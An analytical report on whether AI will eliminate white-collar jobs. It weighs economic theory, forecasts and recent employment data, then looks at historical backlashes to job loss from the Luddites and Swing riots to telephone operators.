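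Some customers will prefer a person, as Altman found when he let an AI answer his messages. This preference will probably continue to provide work in teaching, care and some kinds of advice. In an office, though, the client may meet one adviser and never see the people who prepare the file. Customers who prefer a human adviser at the same price may also change their minds if the human costs ten times as much.

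### If AI is better at everything

One objection is that people could keep working even if AI were better at every task. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a worker or country should specialise in whatever it is relatively best at. Computing power that does bookkeeping can't design medicines at the same time, so if computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare this to humans trading with ants. The stronger party may still gain from the exchange because it is freed to do more valuable work.

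But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Suppose an AI server can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in six minutes. While servers are scarce and rent for $500 an hour, those six minutes cost $50, and a bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour keeps the job. If the rent falls to $5 an hour, the same work costs 50 cents, and the bookkeeper can't charge more than that for that hour.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers what happens in the long run once AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. AI takes over every task essential to growth, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Some inessential work may stay with people. Restrepo's explanation, as reported by Fortune, is that much of what people do for a living may never be important enough to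 be worth automating.

Labour's share of income can shrink almost to nothing without pay falling. If an economy of $30 trillion pays $15 trillion in wages and then grows tenfold while everyone's pay stays the same, labour's share drops from 50 to 5 per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a more pessimistic model by the economist Anton Korinek, in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

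These results require AI that can do everything, a stronger condition than the first premise. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that in such models labour's share of income collapses only if all jobs can eventually be automated, and can otherwise stay stable if progress isn't too fast. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, say Restrepo's predictions apply to a world with abundant computing. In 2036 the best models may still be too expensive for routine work, and comparative advantage would then protect some office jobs, though that protection can't be relied on in later decades.

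### Ten years or three

Businesses have usually been slow to adopt new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity much, because firms had to reorganise around them. AI could well take as long, especially in hospitals, courts and government offices.

But slow adoption only delays job losses, and competition may shorten the delay. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why firms might automate faster than is good even for them. Suppose ten firms share a market. Replacing one worker saves a firm $50,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs the ten firms a total of $60,000. The firm that automates bears only $6,000 of that loss, so it goes ahead. If all ten firms each replace a worker, each saves $50,000 but loses $60,000. These numbers are invented, and the problem disappears if the worker soon finds another job or if whoever gains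 from the automation spends the money instead.

The length of the delay matters a great deal to the people affected. If AI eliminated 30 per cent of a group of 32 million white-collar jobs in the United States, about a fifth of all employment, 9.6 million jobs would be lost. That would be 960,000 jobs a year if the losses were spread over ten years, or 3.2 million a year if they were spread over three.

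The number of people out of work at any moment is roughly the number who lose jobs each year multiplied by how many years each spends looking for another. If 3.2 million people a year lose their jobs and each searches for six months, about 1.6 million are searching at any one time. In a labour force of 170 million, that adds 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

| Time out of work | Added unemployment, loss over ten years | Added unemployment, loss over three years |
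| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| One year | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Two years | 1.1 points | 3.8 points |

The total loss is the same in both columns, but the faster loss adds over three times as much unemployment. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because 3.2 million people a year competing for similar jobs would take longer to find one. A slow loss with six-month searches adds 0.3 points to the unemployment rate, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. A fast loss with two-year searches adds 3.8 points, enough to raise the rate from 4.0 to 7.8 per cent.

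Even in the fast case, unemployment would stay below the 10 to 20 per cent that Amodei predicted. If all 9.6 million people were still looking for work after three years, it would rise by 5.6 points, to just under 10 per cent. To reach Amodei's range, there would have to be larger losses, a wider definition of white-collar work, or job losses that spread to other sectors.

The calculation leaves out retirement, which matters much more if the change is slow. If careers last 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires each year, or 800,000 of the 32 million. By not replacing retirees, firms could make most of the cuts over ten years, but only a quarter of them over three. Some of the young people who would have filled the retirees' jobs would be unemployed instead.

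The sum also assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work, but some will leave the labour force, which would lower the total. Falling demand would raise it above 9.6 million if people who lose office jobs stop eating out and waiters lose work too.

### What economists expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues put many of these questions to 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030 and asked for forecasts of the economy in each case.

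In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including paralegal and clerical work, and matches them on cost and reliability. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent.

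The 14 per cent may already be out of date. The economists' median was 10 per cent, but economists on a separate panel gave a median of 20 per cent when they answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Both surveys closed before most of that year's advances in AI. The forecasts were also only for 2030, so the chance of reaching the rapid scenario by 2036 should be higher.

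| US economists' median forecast | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation rate (62.6% in January 2025) | 61.0% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour's share of output | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Participation would fall even without much progress in AI, mainly because the population is ageing. To isolate the effect of AI, Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect participation of 59.2 per cent in 2050. Participation is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario, or roughly 11 million people in an adult population of about 270 million. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million jobs. Unemployment would rise by only a point because most of those people would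 no longer be looking for work.

Even if AI advances rapidly, the economists expect white-collar work to stay at 20 or 21 per cent of the labour force, while care and service work grows from 46 to 57 per cent by 2050. Superforecasters expect the white-collar share to fall to 16 per cent, a loss of about a fifth. Economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow or shrink by 2030 also bore no relation to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

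To explain why such capable AI would leave the economy close to normal, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and said that trade wars, ageing and lower immigration could offset some of the gains. These are good reasons to expect a delay until 2030, but weaker reasons to expect labour force participation of 55 per cent in 2050, twenty years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks.

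Karger and colleagues acknowledge that displaying historical data prominently in the survey may have drawn respondents' forecasts towards past values. The forecasts were also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts gave about a 14 per cent chance that labour force participation would be below 45 per cent by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

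The economists disagreed much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI explained 40 per cent of the variation in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, while disagreement about the level itself explained 0.2 per cent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 40 per cent may come from economists interpreting the same scenario differently, but the gap is large enough that better capability tests alone probably wouldn't settle the argument about jobs.

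## What employment data show so far

Economists disagree about what capable AI would do to jobs, and the data gathered since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 haven't settled the question. Nobody has found widespread job loss from AI, but researchers have found a growing shortage of jobs for people in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI. They disagree about how much of that shortage AI caused.

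### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) groups workers in ADP's records by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. It then tracks employment in each group from the month of ChatGPT's release.

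The economists revised the paper in August 2026 and summarised the results in *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore at 0.89 ÷ 1.10, or 81 per cent, of where it would be if it had kept pace, which is a gap of 19 per cent. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. (The first version of the paper became known for a figure of 13 per cent, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that one after allowing for shocks to individual firms, so it doesn't belong in the same series.)

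The gap grew mainly because employers hired fewer young people, as in the insurer's hiring freeze. Base pay has hardly changed. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. The revision adds that young people's employment fell in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers' employment rose in jobs that rely on practice. This is roughly what one would expect from software trained on text.

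A gap of 19 per cent doesn't mean that 19 per cent of the jobs have gone. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement* that displaced workers who move into less exposed occupations enlarge the measured decline, because they lower employment in one group and raise it in the other. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five move from the first group to the second. Everyone still has a job, but the ratio is now 95 to 105, a gap of almost 10 per cent.

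The missing jobs are also few compared with total employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard that largely follows the paper's method. It covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people in more than 730 occupations in November 2022. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of these workers, and the two most exposed fifths of occupations held 66 per cent of all jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 225,000 of them had jobs in those two fifths, and the 19 per cent gap comes to about 47,000 missing jobs, or one per cent of the workforce in these firms. Across all ages, jobs grew by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed.

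Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The researchers still think AI may play a meaningful part, because the gap has kept widening and persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

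### Comparisons that find little

Studies of workers of all ages have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment. Using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in its employment, and a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations had the same result, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic also found no clear effect in March 2026, but Meng and Chen note that this comparison could not detect a difference in unemployment smaller than about one percentage point.

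*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In one study it covers, firms that adopted AI increased their staff by 10 per cent over the next two years. AI may not have caused that increase, since a growing firm has more money to spend on new software and would probably have hired anyway.

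The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys about AI use with administrative records on workers and employers. At first they found that AI changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings. In 2026 they found a decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, similar to the American one. But the decline was no larger in workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI than in those that didn't. If AI were replacing junior staff, one would expect the largest declines in workplaces that encouraged its use.

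This doesn't rule out an effect of AI on junior jobs. Employees use AI without encouragement, and a firm can stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve, before it uses much AI itself. By contrast, an American study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, using CVs and job advertisements, found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that hadn't, while senior employment barely changed. The effect may differ between the two countries, or one of the two ways of identifying AI users may be poor. Until it's known which, the firm-level evidence can't strongly support either side.

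### Causes other than AI

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, and the jobs most exposed to AI may also be unusually sensitive to borrowing costs.

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) examined monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. Office and computer workers normally claim much less often than workers in fields such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some later quarters, but most of the change came before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, and claims then levelled off. The timing also matches changes in interest rates. Exposure to AI appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release when the statistical model leaves out interest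 rates, but the effect is no longer statistically significant when the model includes them.

Unemployment insurance claims are a poor way to detect a hiring freeze, because a graduate who never got a first job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, but the gap appeared before ChatGPT was released. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more material that AI can handle found work faster, which would be surprising if employers no longer wanted those skills. The LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, before the AI systems of 2026 existed.

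Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the interest-rate explanation by pointing out that the gap for young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. In an earlier note, they also found that exposed occupations were no more sensitive to rates than others by their measure, whereas Frank and colleagues found that they were more sensitive. Using government records, Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a relative decline of 12.4 per cent among workers aged 22 to 24 by mid-2025 and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rates.

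Pandemic over-hiring is another possible explanation for the decline. Technology firms in particular hired too many people in 2021 and may have been correcting that. This can explain a fall back to normal, but by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, and the later decline took them below it. Remote work is harder to rule out. Beginners learn less when their colleagues work from home, which makes them less worth hiring, and many jobs that can be done from home are also exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that exposure to remote work can explain the falling share of juniors among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap they report remains after accounting for remote work.

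Young workers in these occupations may also be the first to suffer whenever hiring is weak. In a companion paper, Meng and Chen found similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed.

The timing partly resolves the disagreement. SIEPR reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other influences, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. The AI of 2022 could do little office work unaided, so interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain most of the early weakness. AI is a more plausible cause of the weakness since 2024, though nobody has a convincing estimate of its share.

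### How much job loss the comparisons could miss

A study that finds no effect of AI on employment may have missed an effect too small for it to detect. Meng and Chen calculated how large such an undetected effect could be.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them between 1.4 and 2.2 per cent of their total working hours, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour of use.

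Meng and Chen then considered a deliberately extreme case, in which employers turned every saved hour into a cut in employment. That would eliminate about two jobs in an office of 100 people, and between 2.3 and 3.6 million in the whole country, where roughly 163 million people work. Employers haven't cut jobs for every hour saved, since much of the saved time goes into extra work, better work or longer breaks.

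The Budget Lab's method compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so this extreme case would appear in the statistics only as a difference between the two groups. If people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure, the time savings are concentrated in exposed occupations, and employment there would have fallen 4 to 5 per cent behind employment in the less exposed ones.

When Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with data through early 2026, exposed occupations were about 1 per cent ahead, with a margin of error from about 5 per cent behind to about 8 per cent ahead. The extreme case, in which every saved hour becomes lost employment, falls just inside that range. In Meng and Chen's units, the extreme case would produce an effect of 0.36, and the comparison can rule out only effects above 0.39. A second comparison, based on a method of Chandar's, can rule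 out only effects above 0.45, and the extreme case would produce 0.35.

The result with the Budget Lab's method is close and depends on several assumptions. Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing results, and in an earlier run with fewer simulations, one version of the test had ruled out the extreme case. However, their assumption about who uses AI probably overstates the studies' ability to detect an effect. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rise with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they assumed. If that also holds for detailed occupations, the difference between exposed and other jobs would be smaller, and the comparison even less likely to detect it.

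This null result is therefore weak evidence that office jobs are safe. It isn't evidence of harm either, since the best estimate is slightly positive. The comparisons would very probably have detected a 10 per cent fall in employment in exposed occupations relative to the rest, so they largely rule out a collapse so far. But the technology they tested saved about 2 per cent of working time, so the results don't show what would happen if it saved 20 per cent.

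### Missing jobs, announced layoffs and building work

The largest of several widely quoted estimates of AI's effect on national employment is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019, which would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs by now. The actual number is about 31.9 million. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, and that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may account for some of the gap.

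The size of the shortfall depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the whole shortfall disappears. The same report includes a more reliable figure that requires no assumption about trends. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This shows that there is a problem specific to office work, but not what is causing it.

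*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found 208,000 corporate layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and 0.7 per cent of white-collar jobs in total. The count excludes hiring freezes and posts that firms quietly left empty. In June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the monthly layoff figure.

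The bank also estimates that construction work linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs since 2022, beyond the normal trend in construction. Subtracting the announced job cuts from this estimate of excess growth would not show that AI has created a net 111,000 jobs, because the two figures measure different things. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketing staff have the skills to do them. But the estimate does show that spending on AI has raised employment in one part of the economy while AI may have been lowering it in another, so a real loss of office jobs could be missed in total employment. Payrolls shrank slightly in November even with the added construction jobs.

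Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November, 71 per cent more than in October. But the year-to-date total of 692,510 is 41 per cent lower than in 2025, and hiring plans are up by 36 per cent. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of those in the first eleven months of the year to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

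| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gives the figure for November 2025, and its *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the figure for May, which is a record. A few large announcements move the count, so it fell thirtyfold between May and October and recovered most of that drop in a month, although AI's ability to replace people didn't change that much.

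November's count seems to be a case of this. That month Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where the company is based, so this one four-year plan probably explains much of the jump. Product supply also mostly involves making and moving goods, which isn't knowledge work. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count doesn't distinguish layoffs due soon from those due much later.

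Insurance is closer to the office work this report covers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If insurers keep announcing cuts on this scale, their cuts will be better evidence of white-collar job loss than the national total, because insurance work consists largely of the routine cases and letters that AI handles best.

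### Why an employer's explanation is poor evidence

Frank and colleagues use the term "AI washing" for the practice of blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Suppose a software company hired too many people in 2021, its sales have slowed, and it wants to dismiss 1,000 employees. The chief executive can tell shareholders that the company misjudged demand, or that AI now lets it do the same work with fewer staff. The second explanation makes the company look efficient and modern, and no outsider can easily disprove it.

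A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work. Andy Challenger said in April that the money for jobs is going to AI even where AI isn't replacing them, Lichtenberg reports. These layoffs result from spending on AI, not from displacement, and they could stop when the investment boom ends.

Employers can also understate AI's role. Those who fear bad publicity have a reason not to mention AI, and those who freeze hiring don't have to announce anything. Personnel executives say that AI shows up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. The Challenger count could therefore be too high or too low, and it can't be corrected from the announcements alone.

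In a Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites, only 5 per cent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. This is better evidence than press releases because firms have less reason to impress a statistical agency than to impress their shareholders. However, managers may not know how many people they would have hired without AI.

Layoff announcements deserve more trust when they name the work AI changes, because staff and customers can check the claim. They can't do this when a company says only that it is "reorganising around AI". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) passes on advice from Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a labour-data company, that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes. For example, an insurer might say it is closing 20 drafting posts because software now drafts its routine letters. If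 it hires 20 contractors to draft letters six months later, the claim was false.

### What to watch through 2028

The next two years should be more informative than the last four, mainly because AI can now do much more and people use it more. These are the readings most likely to change a reasonable person's mind:

| Reading | Would favour displacement by AI | Would favour other causes or a small effect |
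| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment gap by age | Spreads to workers over 25 | Stays among the youngest, or closes |
| Hiring if interest rates fall | Recovers everywhere except in exposed jobs | Recovers in exposed jobs too |
| Similar firms with high and low AI use | Heavy users hire fewer juniors | No difference, as in Denmark |
| Output per office worker | Rises quickly while staff numbers fall | Stays on its earlier trend |
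| Exposed occupations as AI hours grow | Fall behind by more than the margin of error | Keep pace |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already finds faint signs of the first pattern among people up to age 34. A clear gap among people in their thirties would be hard to attribute to remote work or a bad year for graduates. The productivity data so far support the sceptics, as the lab finds no break in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment.

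In the last row, AI's share of working hours doubles to about 12 per cent and each hour with AI saves as much time as it does now. If firms turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment in exposed occupations would fall about 9 per cent behind, a gap the Budget Lab's comparison could detect even with its present margin of error. Finding no gap would then give the sceptics real evidence that firms use saved time for something other than cutting staff. Researchers will need better records of AI hours in each occupation to test this properly, and Meng and Chen urge the organisations that track employment to publish them.

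A recession before the end of 2028 would make most of these tests unreliable. Employers would cut office jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, but many would attribute the cuts to it, and young workers in exposed occupations would fall behind as they did in 2001 and 2008. The comparison between similar firms would be the most useful remaining test, since a recession hits firms whether or not they use AI.

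## When job loss has led to backlash, and when it has not

The third premise is that if AI eliminates office jobs, the people who lose out will turn against the technology, its makers or the government. Some earlier waves of job loss led to arson or protest votes, while others drew almost no reaction. Job loss alone clearly isn't enough to cause a backlash, and the past cases give some idea of what else is needed.

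### Frames and threshing machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire. They spread to Yorkshire, where skilled cloth finishers destroyed shearing frames, and to Lancashire, where workers attacked power looms. The stocking knitters had long worked with frames. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and hired people who hadn't served an apprenticeship.

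Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812. According to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), the government also sent 12,000 troops against the rioters, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808, and the riots achieved nothing beyond this response. Textile workers had good reason to be afraid. As power looms spread, hand-loom weavers' earnings fell to bare subsistence. Across Britain, real wages rose by only 14 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 46 per cent.

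The Captain Swing riots, also named after an invented leader, began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers and local craftsmen committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting and machine breaking across 45 counties. Their main target was the threshing machine, which separates grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Rioters attacked 514 of these machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

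Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, the enclosure of common land and the strain on poor relief, but had no hard evidence on how much each mattered. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure the machines' effect. They used agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, often for farm sales, to find which parishes had threshing machines. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of those with a known machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

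That gap could misstate the effect of machines, because farmers may have avoided them where they feared trouble, or bought them in parishes that were restless for other reasons. To address this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Clay has no obvious effect on riots except through what farmers grow and which machines they buy, and before 1830 clay parishes were no calmer than others. In the Swing years, they had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes without clay.

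From this comparison, Caprettini and Voth estimate that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That number is hard to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Most machines were never advertised in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement for one. If one machine in nine was advertised everywhere, each recorded machine stands for nine real ones. By this rough correction, one extra machine led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect.

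The effect also depended on whether labourers could leave. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where labourers had kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work in the smaller samples. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match, so one should ask why the forest was dry. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had also made unrest more likely in 1830.

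There is weak evidence that riots slowed the adoption of new technology. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas with riots adopted new technology and took out patents more slowly for decades afterwards, but the published article doesn't repeat this.

### Lost factory work and votes

In modern democracies, the reaction to lost factory work shows up mainly in elections. The best-studied case involves trade rather than automation. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2000. They measured how exposed each area's industries were to Chinese competition, and isolated the growth in imports that came from changes in China rather than in American demand. To separate the effects of trade from those of automation, they compared areas with similar shares of manufacturing, routine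 work and jobs that firms could move abroad.

Autor and colleagues compare an area more exposed than three quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter. By 2016, the more exposed area was 13 percentage points more likely to have gained a conservative Republican in Congress, and its Republican share of the presidential vote had risen by about one percentage point more since 2000. The effect on seats can be much larger than the effect on votes because a small shift in votes can decide a close race. Left-wing donors also gave more in exposed areas, and liberal Democrats gained seats in those where white residents were a minority. Autor and colleagues call the evidence "strong though not definitive", and several of the estimates, including the two on Republican gains, are only marginally statistically significant.

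Frey and colleagues used a similar design for industrial robots. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the growth in robots per thousand workers in each industry between 2011 and 2015, then measured how far its counties swung towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. They controlled for Chinese imports, routine work and jobs that could move abroad. They repeated the analysis with each area's 1980 mix of industries, which later local troubles couldn't have affected. On their preferred estimate, a highly exposed county swung about 0.9 points further than a lightly exposed one. A second check, based on robot adoption in Europe, was too imprecise to be useful once they included all the controls.

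Both teams calculate that the Democrats would have won in 2016 without much of the shock they studied. Autor and colleagues get this result by halving the growth in Chinese imports. Frey and colleagues get it by removing 95 per cent of the growth in robots, and even then Pennsylvania, which decides the outcome, goes to the Democrats by only 0.01 percentage points. Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by fewer than 78,000 votes combined. Almost anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have changed the result, so the calculations are not evidence that either shock had a large effect.

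European data also link robot adoption to support for the radical right, with a larger estimated effect. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone already displaced by a robot may now work in a shop. The paper instead measured exposure by estimating which jobs a person with the same characteristics would probably have held before the robots came, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), used the pace of adoption in other countries to rule out purely national causes.

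More exposed voters were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than less exposed ones, according to Bocconi University. Average support was only about 5 per cent. The difference remained after allowing for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status, and globalisation. Job insecurity can itself make people more hostile to immigrants, so allowing for that hostility may remove part of the effect being measured.

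Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) found that support for the populist right came mainly from routine workers who kept their jobs while their occupation shrank and lost standing, rather than from those who became unemployed. It used surveys that followed the same workers for years in several European countries, which helps separate the effect of a changing job from lifelong differences between people. The study separates automation from other causes less clearly than the research on robots does, because routine jobs also shrink when firms move them abroad. The finding still matters for office work. Earlier research by Kurer and Aina Gallego, as reported in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024), found that routine occupations shrink mostly because fewer people enter and more leave, and that many workers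 stay until early retirement. In the insurer's hiring freeze, the 80 people who remain could be the ones who become angry.

Most of this research is about people harmed by new technology, but Magistro and colleagues cite two studies that also cover those who gained from it. In Britain between 1997 and 2017, workers with middle and high levels of education benefited from new technology and became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. In German regions with many robots, new service and professional jobs made up for the lost routine jobs, and people in the new jobs tended to back mainstream parties. If AI mainly harms educated office workers, this politically stabilising group could shrink.

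The voting studies are good evidence that job losses change how people vote, but weaker evidence that people turn against the technology, because hardly any party campaigned against robots. Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology.

### The telephone exchange and the automation scare

In 1920, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which ran most of the national network, installed automatic switching in more than half of it. A city's exchange usually changed over in a single night, which eliminated most of its operators' jobs, but no revolt followed.

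Frey and colleagues count telephone operators among the workers who mostly moved into better-paid jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found less favourable outcomes in *Answering the Call of Automation*, which compared cities that automated their exchanges at different times and traced individual operators through the census. Young women who entered the labour market after automation were as likely to find work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. But ten years after the machines arrived, the women who had been operators at the time were more likely than similar women to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working.

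The absence of a revolt doesn't mean that no telephone operators lost out. Most were young and stayed only a few years, often until they married, so AT&T could shrink its staff partly through attrition. It planned changeovers to dial service well ahead and hired temporary operators for the last months. The operators were also poorly placed to resist. Their union won a strike in New England in 1919 but lost another in 1923 and collapsed.

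In the early 1960s, many Americans expected automatic machinery and computers to cause mass unemployment. The unemployment rate reached 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and the next year President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep people employed while automation replaced workers. In 1964, a group of academics and activists argued in a memorandum to President Johnson, *The Triple Revolution*, that machines would soon need so little human help that the government should guarantee everyone an income. Congress set up a commission on automation the same year.

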